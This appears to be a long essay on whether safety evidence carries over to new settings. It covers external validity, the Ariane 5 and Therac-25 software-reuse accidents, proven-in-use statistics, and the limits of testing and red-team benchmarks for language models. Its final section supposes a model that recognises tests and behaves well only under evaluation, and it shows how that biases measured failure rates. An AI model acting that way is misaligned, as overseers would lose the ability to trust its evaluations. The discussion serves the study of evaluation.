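In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie start from the fact that causes rarely work alone. In 1996 California cut its class sizes after a Tennessee experiment found that pupils learned more in small classes. California acted quickly and across the whole state, and the results were disappointing because it lacked supporting factors that Tennessee had, namely enough qualified teachers and classrooms.

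On this account, "it worked there" is a reason to expect "it will work here" only if the practice can play the same causal role here and the supporting factors are present. Each of these premises needs its own evidence, and even an excellent experiment in the source setting does not make up for a guess about either.

Whether a practice plays the same role in two places can depend on how one describes it. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a nutrition programme advised mothers on feeding their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh did much less good, and one explanation is that men often did the shopping there while mothers-in-law decided who ate what. A more general lesson, "teach whoever controls the child's food", might have carried over better than "teach the mothers", but applying it requires finding out who controls the food.

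For staged release, the supporting factors include:

- The first users resemble the rest.
- Failures appear soon after release.
- The alarm recognises them.
- The old version is still available.
- The harm to the first users is small or reversible.

The fourth factor is easy to supply for a chatbot, because ordinary code can switch between models. The fifth depends on what the system can do. An operator can switch off a chatbot that misquotes refunds before the errors cost much, but if an AI agent deletes a customer's records, going back to the old model will not restore them.

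A list like this turns a vague worry into questions people can investigate, but the account doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. Cartwright and Hardie suggest imagining that a policy has failed and asking why. Engineers who try this with a learned system will find it easiest to imagine failures like those they have already seen.

### Can anyone know enough about the target?

Khosrowi argues that the usual methods either assume the difficult part or fall into the circle. Two populations can differ in how common a factor is, in how it affects the result, or in whether it belongs to the mechanism. Economists' methods correct for the first difference by reweighting, as the transport formula does, but assume the populations are similar in the other two respects.

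Suppose that the effect of schooling on test scores is `b + gW`, where W is the amount of extra teaching and g is how much each unit adds to the effect. In the source, b is 1, g is 0.5 and W is 4, so the effect is 3 points. In the target, W is only 2, and reweighting predicts an effect of 2 points. But if children there mock classmates who need extra teaching, g might be −0.5, which would make the true effect zero. The surest way to learn g in the target is to vary both schooling and extra teaching there, but that experiment would also measure the effect of schooling without data from the source.

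Khosrowi thinks process tracing, which looks like a way round this problem, had an unusual advantage in the aflatoxin case. People had already eaten aflatoxin and already had cancer, so researchers could study data on both. Policy makers, however, usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has tried in the target. For instance, free bed nets reduce malaria only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. In a region that has never had nets, existing records cannot show what residents would do with them.

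Khosrowi's solution is to use other kinds of evidence. Researchers can test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and they can ask residents what they would do with a net. People may answer wrongly or strategically, and even honest answers will not show how much malaria the nets would prevent. But the answers may still rule out an important difference.

A company that has never staged the release of a model has the same gap in its records. It can likewise test the alarm and the switch back to the old model separately, and ask its support staff whether they would notice a wrong answer about refunds. It can also change the target, which malaria researchers mostly cannot do. Reiss describes how the US Federal Communications Commission did this with its radio spectrum auctions. Economists tested different rules in the laboratory, and the Commission then used the ones that had worked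 best in its real auctions. Similarly, the company could make its chatbot take refund terms from a database and have ordinary code check each answer against it, so that a wrong answer about refunds would set off an alarm much as a crash does.

### When the inference is deductive

Marcellesi (2015), in *External Validity: Is There Still a Problem?*, rejects the demand that a good prediction must break the circle. He holds that we already have a satisfactory account of when predictive inferences of this kind are good, and that some of them are deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The New York example is deductive because the effect in New York follows by arithmetic from a correct diagram, the results from Los Angeles and the ages of New Yorkers. The inference is valid regardless of how much anyone had to learn about New York to draw the diagram.

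Marcellesi seems to me right about validity, and Khosrowi about how hard the premises are to establish. An argument can be valid even when one of its premises takes so much to establish that the source experiment becomes superfluous.

 

Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, add that deductive reasoning about causes also needs assumptions about construct validity, which is roughly whether the things researchers measured are what their labels suggest. For example, "failure" meant a crash when the company staged its app releases, but it would mean a misleading answer from the chatbot. An argument that uses the same word for both can look valid when it isn't. The company can guard against this by listing its argument's premises, defining each term, and marking the premises for which it has no evidence.

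### Studying the target directly

Reiss would have the company start with the claim it cares about, that staged release will reduce harm from this chatbot, and ask what evidence that claim needs, instead of asking whether staged release carries over. Gadenne, in *External Validity and the New Inductivism in Experimental Economics*, similarly calls the criterion of external validity "superfluous and misleading".

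Reiss supports this with arithmetic. Suppose the best direct study of the target would make a claim 70% likely to be true. The indirect route has two uncertain steps, a study of the source and an inference from source to target. If the inference is 85% reliable, the source study has to be about 82% reliable for the indirect route to match the direct study, because 0.85 × 0.82 is roughly 0.70.

This calculation somewhat understates the case for extrapolation, since a practice might work in the target even if it does not work in the source. If the chance of that is 30%, the source study needs to be only about 73% reliable. The calculation also assumes a company must choose between the two routes, although it can use both.

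Researchers can find direct evidence without running an experiment. Reiss looks for patterns that one would expect if the claim were true, and for patterns that rule out other explanations. When some people suspected that faulty diagnosis explained the figures for lung cancer deaths, a 1955 study showed that the errors would have to be about ten times as great among men as among women, which was hard to believe. Similarly, if complaints fell after the chatbot company withdrew a model, the company would have to check that they had not fallen merely because the holiday season was over.

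Findings from the source can still help. Mice and rats exposed to vinyl chloride developed a very rare liver cancer, and researchers later found the same cancer in exposed humans. The cancer is so rare that there were few other explanations to rule out. Reiss also counts a positive animal test as some evidence that a substance is dangerous to humans, because every known human carcinogen that researchers have adequately tested on animals has caused cancer in at least one species.

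He says that external validity plays no role in this reasoning. That is hard to accept, because the regularity is itself a finding about how animals relate to humans, and it rests on many substances that researchers studied in both. Software engineers have no comparable record for programs and language models, and they have seldom measured their practices even on ordinary programs. Their experience can suggest what to look for in a chatbot, but it can't yet support a conclusion the way an animal test does.

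Reiss's advice suits AI better than medicine in one respect, because a company can run a chatbot thousands of times on test questions without hurting anyone. The advice is least helpful when the feared harm is rare and severe, or when the system does not exist yet. In those cases, direct evidence is scarce and people rely on experience from other fields.

### Is computer security the right field to learn from?

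Writers on AI have had much the same argument about computer security. In *The Security Mindset*, Schneier (2008) described security professionals' habit of noticing how things could go wrong. When a friend was surprised that a toy company would mail live ants to an ant farm's owner, Schneier was more interested that it would mail them to anyone he named.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the idea in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His example is a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Someone trying a billion random inputs a second would not hit a bad one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understands the program might still find one. Yudkowsky argues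 that the attacker's intelligent search for bad inputs matters more than the attacker's malice. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* applies this to AI systems smarter than their designers, which may find ways of pursuing their objectives that the designers never foresaw.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes between blocking the attacks one can imagine, which he calls ordinary paranoia, and removing the assumptions on which safety depends. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the file of passwords. A better one stores only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can practically unscramble, so a thief who reads the file still cannot log in. Similarly, he would have an AI that might improve itself overnight stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, so that nobody has to guess how fast it could improve. A sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, says that this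 way of thinking matters most for new kinds of system, whose builders cannot look up established good practice.

Quintin Pope replied in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a response to a podcast interview, that machine learning is too strange for intuitions from security to be much use. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some networks with little loss of performance, or combine skills by adding and subtracting the changes that training made to the weights. Doubling a model's size usually works, unlike doubling the size of a rocket's fuel tanks. Pope also argues that training has no adversary. If a defence blocks 99% of new attacks, attackers adapt until it blocks almost none, but the training algorithm won't adapt to defeat a technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time.

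Part of this dispute is factual, including the question of how fragile learned systems are. *Security Mindset*, a post by someone who used to teach the subject to software developers, holds that a system will have any failure its designers did not deliberately prevent. Pope's examples count against this as a general rule, since nobody designed networks to tolerate having their layers swapped. But the examples mostly show that a model's abilities survive such changes. Researchers can test separately whether its good behaviour also survives, by making the same changes and measuring that behaviour.

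A second factual question is how often training produces a system that works against its developers. Pope accepts that such a system would be an adversary, and that some users already are. His critics mostly accept that the training algorithm has no hostile intentions, but they reply that its search for whatever scores well may produce an adversary, so developers must choose the objective with great care. Pope wrote that ChatGPT did not try to jailbreak itself, but evidence about the chatbots of 2023 is no longer enough to answer the question, given the security agencies' 2026 warnings about AI agents.

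The 99% figure can mean two very different things. A technique might give 99 out of 100 trained models good values, or it might make a single model behave well on 99% of inputs. In the second case, a user who searches for the remaining 1% will find it, as in Yudkowsky's example.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts about learned systems. Pope argues that if the security mindset were useful in many fields, more people would have learned it, and that it would be a terrible way to raise children. The second argument replaces an analogy to computer security with an analogy to child-rearing. A child and a language model both learn from experience, while a hacked program and a badly trained model can both fail because something searched for a weakness and found it. As with rats and mice, the better comparison is with the case that shares the mechanism behind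 the outcome in question, even if another case has more resemblances.

People also disagree about how much weight to give an imperfect analogy when a mistake could be disastrous. One commenter on Pope's post cared little about how likely disaster was and mainly wanted to avoid the worst outcomes. Someone with that attitude will take a warning from computer security seriously even if it probably does not apply. Others object that security failures get far more attention than successes, so the field's experience makes disaster look more common than it is. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a related complaint about a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, saying it offered parables and analogies where it needed evidence. By contrast, a review of *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, a post about software security, called the field one of the best places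 to learn about the challenges of controlling AI.

Whether security lessons transfer to a company's chatbot depends on the threat. When users look for a prompt that gets around the chatbot's rules, the mechanism is one security engineers know, and Pope agrees that adversaries are present. To learn what values a round of training will instil, the company needs evidence from training. Yudkowsky's advice to remove assumptions is useful in both cases because it doesn't require anyone to decide how similar the two fields are. For example, a pause that takes effect without an operator watching is safer than one that needs an operator to react in time, provided the pause works.

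## Two reuse failures within conventional software: Ariane 5 and Therac-25

Engineers often reuse code that has worked before, following the lesson that a component with a good record is safer than a new one. That lesson failed in two well-documented accidents, even though the old and new machines in each case were conventional and belonged to the same family.

### A rocket on a new trajectory

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996 and exploded about 40 seconds into the flight sequence. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, a unit that measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The unit's software was practically the same as that used on Ariane 4.

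Part of that software aligned the unit before launch. It had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this allowed the launch team to resume a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 was prepared for launch differently and didn't need the feature. The engineers kept it anyway, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

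The rocket failed in five steps:

1. The alignment code calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. It converted this number to a 16-bit integer, a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. Ariane 5 gains horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the number was too large.
3. The conversion caused an error, and the unit's computer shut down, as its specification required after any such error.
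4. The main computer could not switch to the backup unit, which ran identical software and had stopped for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
5. The main computer processed the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which a spare unit handles well, but a design error is present in both copies.

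They also knew that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the horizontal bias and two others unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large safety margin. On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias could not reach the limit. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

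The selection diagram for this case is a chain. The trajectory determines the horizontal velocity, which determines the horizontal bias, which determines whether the conversion fails and the rocket loses its guidance. The relevant S-node points into the trajectory, and every later mechanism was the same in both rockets. Reweighting would therefore be enough if Ariane 4 had produced values like Ariane 5's, but it never had. The transport formula requires the software's behavior at those values, and reweighting cannot supply it, just as it could not for the programmers with 30 years of experience.

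The board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the fault on the ground by feeding the unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The project also considered including the real units in its simulations of whole flights. It could either use a three-axis moving table, which was quite expensive, or replace all the sensor signals with computed ones, which was cheaper. The project chose the cheaper method but abandoned it in 1992, partly because the artificial signals were not precise enough and partly because engineers considered the unit already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

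Someone could also have checked without test equipment, by calculating the horizontal bias from the planned trajectory and comparing it with the limit. But they would have needed to know the limit existed, and the unit's specification did not mention it. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would simulate real trajectories on the unit's electronics, switch off the alignment code after lift-off and stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

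### A radiation machine without its interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of the machines, and six patients received massive overdoses from them between June 1985 and January 1987. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

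Leveson's *Medical Devices* explains the basic hazard. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times as strong as the one used in electron treatment, because the beam has to strike a target and pass through a filter that absorbs much of it. A turntable moves the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam comes on while the turntable is in the wrong position, the patient receives an enormous dose.

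AECL had helped build two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both machines could work without their computers, which only added convenience, and both had hardware interlocks that stopped the beam if something was wrong. AECL reused code from both models in the Therac-25 but did not reproduce all the interlocks, leaving many of their checks to software.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, then corrected it to "e" for electrons. The Therac-25 took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction that an operator finished within that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam kept its X-ray settings. The doctor had prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations suggested that the patient had received between 16,500 and 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. In April, the same operator made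 the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

The Therac-20 had the same bug. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week when new students started using the machine, and then not at all for months. After hearing about the accidents in Texas, the physicist Frank Borger worked out that the students' unusual ways of editing a prescription were triggering the bug. Each time, protective circuits had kept the beam off, so the Therac-20 had a clean injury record despite its faulty software.

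In the selection diagram, the operator's editing affects whether the beam and turntable match, and a mismatch can cause an overdose. The S-node points to the overdose because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 responded differently to a mismatch. The interlock explains this difference, so we can add it to the graph as a variable and move the S-node there. But this would help only if some of the older machines had run without interlocks, and none had. Evidence about how editing leads to mismatches carries over much better. If hospitals had counted mismatches instead of injuries, the Therac-20's record would have been a warning about the Therac-25.

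Reuse only partly explains the six overdoses. A different coding fault caused the January 1987 overdose at Yakima, Washington. The software increased a counter where it should have set a fixed value, and when the counter rolled over to zero, the software skipped a safety check. An AECL manager said that the hardware and software changes planned after the Texas accidents but not yet installed would also have prevented this overdose.

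AECL could have learned about the editing bug cheaply by asking Therac-20 users how often their fuses blew, and why. It could also have had experienced operators correct prescriptions at full speed in an empty room while someone measured the dose. The hospital physicist in Tyler did this after the second accident there, with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. However, an AECL engineer could not reproduce the error until the physicist told him to type quickly, so a test without that hint might have missed it. Keeping the interlocks would have added to the cost of each machine, but they would have worked without anyone having to anticipate the fault.

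### When a good record counts as evidence

AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, on the assumption that simulator tests and use in the field had reduced them. The "proven in use" argument is a more careful version of this reasoning, which treats a long operating record as evidence that a component is reliable enough for a new application. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, allows such arguments, and companies rely on them. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalled assessing one for the US nuclear regulator. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors on the grounds that it had supposedly run for four or five decades without failing.

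Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, set strict conditions for counting such a record:

- The inputs in the new use have exactly the same distribution as those in the record.
- Someone detected and recorded every failure, including failures that other failures masked.
- The software starts each run in a known state, so that earlier runs do not affect later ones.
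- The likelihood of failure stays constant over time.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result.

The last condition is hard to check by asking the developers. In one assessment, the developers were sure that their software did not depend on GPS signals, and had even tried to avoid that dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

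Ariane 5 did not meet the first condition, and the Therac-20's record did not meet the second, because nobody had recognised the blown fuses as software failures. Both records were also short. Even when all the conditions hold, it takes about 300,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident that software will fail less than once in 100,000 hours, which is the least demanding level in the standard for software that runs continuously. Under the rough assumptions in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015), the Therac-25 had run for about 50,000 hours before its first overdose. The Ariane 4 unit would have run for only 116 hours, even counting every flight up to 2003. But a longer record would not have prevented the Ariane 5 failure, because even a million flights on Ariane 4's trajectory would not have revealed the fault.

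Engineers disagree about how strict the first condition should be. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) uses an invented example to criticise the standard, which at the time required only "sufficiently similar" use. A temperature sensor has run for half a million hours without failing. A new customer's plant exposes it to extreme heat for hours every day, whereas older plants got that hot only in emergencies. The heat is within the sensor's specification, but it makes some replacement chips send more error signals, which eventually overflow a log and crash the software. In the older plants, operators shut everything down after an emergency, so the log never filled. In the new plant, the sensor fails every two weeks, but the customer can accept only one failure in about ten years.

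Schäbe and Braband think that similar environments are enough. They rely on a theorem that if a program has many independent faults, and random inputs rarely trigger each one, its failures follow a simple statistical pattern called a Poisson process. The theorem gives good reason to expect a steady failure rate within one environment, but it does not show that the rate will be the same in another.

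On the other side, *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter, rules out relaxing the conditions even slightly, because software can behave very differently on either side of a decision point. That is true of individual inputs, but less so of the average failure rate. Suppose that a program handles each input separately, and that one input in 1,000 is of a new kind while the rest arrive as before. The failure rate can then rise by at most one in 1,000, even if the program fails on every new input. That increase might be tolerable for a shop's search box, but it would be about a hundred times too much for a safety function that may fail only once in 100,000 uses. The more reliable the software has to be, therefore, the more similar the two environments have to be.

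Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, offers a way to give a record partial credit. An operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. If the profile changes, some parts of the program will run more often than before, and any faults in them will have more chances to cause a failure. Bishop multiplies the worst-case failure rate from the old profile by a factor S:

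`S = Σ_j (L_j / L) × (q'_j / q_j)`

Here `L_j / L` is the share of the program's lines in part j, and `q_j` and `q'_j` are how often that part runs under the old and new profiles. In a toy program with three parts of equal length, one part always runs, followed by one of two branches.

| Part | Old profile | New profile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always runs | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Branch 1 | 99% | 50% | 0.5 |
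| Branch 2 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

The three ratios average about 17, so the new users should allow for a failure rate 17 times as high. If use shifts the other way, from an even split to 99% and 1%, the factor is 1 and the old bound still holds. A record that covers all parts of a program well is therefore more useful than an equally long record of a single path.

This method would have missed the fault in Ariane 5. The unprotected conversion ran about as often per flight as on Ariane 4, so its ratio would have been close to 1, but the size of the number being converted had changed. Bishop acknowledges this limitation and assumes that the mix of harmless and harmful values within each part stays the same.

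*Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Bishop, 2013) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Leveson said that Ariane 5 disproved the assumption behind arguments from hours of successful operation. Ladkin replied that it only violated one of the statistical method's conditions, because the old and new inputs did not overlap. He also conceded that the conditions mostly make the method impractical for real systems. Leveson's objection does not invalidate the statistics, but few engineers will be able to justify using them.

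### What this means for a more distant target

The differences that made these records worthless were small, and the engineers knew about them. The Ariane partners discussed the new trajectory and decided to leave it out of a specification, and AECL chose to do without the interlocks. The two accidents show that a good record and close similarity between the old and new systems are not enough to establish that reused software is safe, even when engineers can read every line of the code. They cannot show how often reuse fails, because reused software that works doesn't prompt an inquiry.

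A language model differs more from conventional software than Ariane 5 did from Ariane 4, and engineers can't read a limit like 32,767 from its weights to compare with the new inputs. It is also easy to remove a safeguard from around a model, as happened when the Therac-25 dropped its predecessor's hardware interlocks. Suppose a company's chatbot drafts replies about refunds, and staff correct them before sending. After a year without complaints, the company lets the chatbot send its replies directly. The lack of complaints is weak evidence of how the chatbot will perform alone, because staff were catching its errors. How often they corrected drafts would be a better guide, if the company kept a record.

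## Testing before release

A company whose product has no useful track record can create one by testing. Before its chatbot starts answering customers directly, the company can ask it a few thousand questions and count the wrong answers. Programmers test mostly to find faults they can correct. But to decide whether to release a system, a company also needs to estimate from the tests how often it will fail in use, even if 1,000 tests turn up no failures.

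### What a clean result proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and testers pick n inputs at random from its operational profile. If the tests are independent, the probability that they all pass is `(1 − p)^n`. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 tests, this is `0.99^300`, or about 5%. If all 300 tests pass, the testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

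The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of tests. Setting `(1 − p)^n` equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives `n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05`, and the right-hand side is close to −3. When p is small, `ln(1 − p)` is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is:

`p ≈ 3/n`

For software that runs continuously, hours of operation take the place of tests. The best-known requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing whether a program meets that requirement would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

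The requirement itself is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Aviation's software standard at the time avoided the difficulty by specifying good practice instead of a numerical target for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed.

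### A limit older than AI

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t hours without failing, should give it a probability of `t / (t + s)` of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, they should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. They would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of lasting another billion.

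Fixing faults during testing does not solve this problem. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th failure and the 130th. This was less than a fourfold improvement, but it took nearly twelve times as much testing. The faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

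A good development process gives some reason for confidence in a program before testing starts, but not much. If a method has produced ten programs, all reliable enough, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will also be reliable enough is 11/12. That leaves a one-in-twelve chance that it won't be, which is far too high for aircraft software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from the same year, Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could speed up testing. For a failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single unit would expect to wait 1.14 million years for its first failure. Running 10,000 units at once would reduce this to 114 years. But the calculation depends on how often the system receives inputs, and a flight controller handles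 about ten a second. If a system received only one input a day, and testers could run each in a tenth of a second, they would need about 16 months. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because such systems rarely control aircraft, and because checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it.

By 2011, computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message "still valid". With more tests available, the main doubts become whether the simulation is faithful and whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is correct, makes mistakes. The lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can feasibly collect. Littlewood and Strigini therefore rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody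 can ever show a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

So for ordinary software, testing could support modest claims about reliability but not the extreme ones that some critical uses require. This reasoning does not depend on how the system came to behave as it does, so it applies unchanged to a language model.

### How much a benchmark can certify

A chatbot is in one way easier to test than a flight controller, because it answers separate requests and a company can run thousands of copies at once, much as with Butler and Finelli's slow system. But it is harder to find an oracle, a way to decide whether each output is correct, because people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful or whether legal advice is correct.

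Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what developers may conclude when a model gives no harmful answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test prompts. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of such prompts or has improved to 0.05%. A model with the higher rate would answer all 520 prompts harmlessly with probability 59%, and one with the lower rate with probability 77%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, where a ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence either way. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of 44% after a clean result.

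| Harm rate in question | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Likelihood ratio against half that rate | Clean prompts needed to shift the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Kaur still sees some value in benchmarks. For a harm that a bad model would produce 1% of the time, 520 prompts with no harmful answers are strong evidence of safety. Even one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, though less strongly, because a bad model should have produced about five. When a bad model's rate would be below about 0.13%, a single harmful answer is stronger evidence of danger than a clean result is of safety. If nobody can run more than 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot even halve the odds that the model is bad when a bad model's rate would be below about 1.4 in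 100,000. Developers worried about harms that rare need other evidence.

How rare a harm can be and still matter depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the system is unsafe, would want 915 test prompts with no harmful response if the rate of harm to be ruled out is 1%, but about 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

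These figures are accurate only if the prompts are independent trials, and they seldom are. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, 520 prompts provide only about as much information as 150 independent ones.

Skilled attackers can test a model much better than a fixed list of prompts can. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign, a sustained attempt to make a model misbehave, that would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. The same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if a campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, its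 failure is only very weak evidence that the model is safe. To find out how good a campaign is, developers have to try it on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories often have such models but almost never publish the results of these trials.

For some tasks, researchers can also measure rare errors with far fewer samples. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% normally takes some 10 million random tests. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) reduced this number in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* by using the tendency of a model's failures to cluster. They turned school mathematics problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each. For example, on a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures involved the fraction 2/7.

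The method starts with random versions, notes which values appear in the failures, and tests those values more often in the next round. At the end, it reduces the weight of each failure in proportion to how much it oversampled that version. Suppose 1% of problems contain 2/7, and the model gets a tenth of these wrong and no others. On average, 1,000 random tests would produce one failure. If half the tests contained 2/7, they would produce 50 failures, each counting for a fiftieth, which gives the same rate of 0.1% with much less random error.

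In the best case, Kim and colleagues needed 156 times fewer samples than with random testing. They could also distinguish two models with error rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on the same template. However, they knew the correct answer to every problem and had a complete list of the possible inputs. They also left out models that failed too rarely on a template, because the method has nothing to learn from until it finds a few failures. The method is therefore good for measuring how often a known kind of failure occurs, but not for showing that an unseen kind is absent.

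### No agreed operational profile

All of these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble those in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much this matters, using the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A careful tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will report an accuracy of 94%, while an equally careful tester with the opposite mix will report 86%. In Germany, where there are about four cats for every three dogs, the system would get 90.7% right. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the results for each animal by its share of the population, which is the transport formula with species in place of age.

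Wiesbrock is mainly interested in automatic trains that detect obstacles on the track. Engineers can list the signals, crossings and kinds of weather that a train will meet, and estimate how often each occurs. Nobody can do this for a general-purpose language model. A school and a law firm may use the same model for different work, and their staff will find new uses as they learn what it can do. Attackers choose inputs because the model fails on them. An AI agent also affects its own inputs, since what it reads next depends on which file it opened or which message it sent.

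Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program is reliable only in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to test it in one environment and predict its reliability in another. Kaur makes the point formally. Suppose a model does harm on only one kind of input, which is very rare in the tests but makes up almost all of real use. The tests can then find no harm, however many are run, so without an assumption connecting them to real use, they put no upper limit on the harm rate after release.

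Kaur also compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 questions that people had asked chatbots. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity score of about 0.18 with each other, but only about 0.06 with the real questions. This is unsurprising, as most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble the requests of people who do, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test this.

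A company can reweight a chatbot's test results in the same way if it knows how common each kind of request is in use. If the invented company's staff have answered refund questions for years, their records may show this. Even then, reweighting can achieve less if the tests were poorly chosen. Suppose the company runs 1,000 tests with no failures, only 20 of which concern cancelled subscriptions. It then raises its prices, and half of all customers ask about cancelling. The 1,000 tests seemed to show that the failure rate was at most 0.3%. But 20 tests without a failure show only that the rate on cancellations is at most about 14%, so as many as 7% of all answers could be wrong.

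If no tests had covered cancellations, reweighting the results could not have shown how the system would handle them, just as Ariane 4's flight record could not show how its software would behave on Ariane 5's new trajectory. Reweighting also doesn't help against attackers, who will change the mix of requests as soon as they find a request that works.

A developer can make the problem smaller by narrowing the system's use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim makes sense only with a stated "operational envelope", which covers the intended users, expected inputs and available tools. The evidence holds only while these stay materially the same, so a new model version or a changed tool means retesting the affected parts. A developer can define such an envelope for a refund chatbot, but will find it hard to define one for a general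 assistant sold for every purpose.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a perfect sample of real requests will mislead if the model can tell that it is in a test and behaves differently as a result. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1% of real cases. It recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those, while in the other 10% it acts as it would in use. The testers will then measure a rate of 0.1%:

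`measured rate = (1 − 0.9) × 1% = 0.1%`

Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias. The upper limit on the failure rate calculated from clean results has the same problem. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers would put the limit at 0.1%, but only about 300 of those tests were informative, so the correct limit is 1%. If the model recognised every test, the testers could not set a limit.

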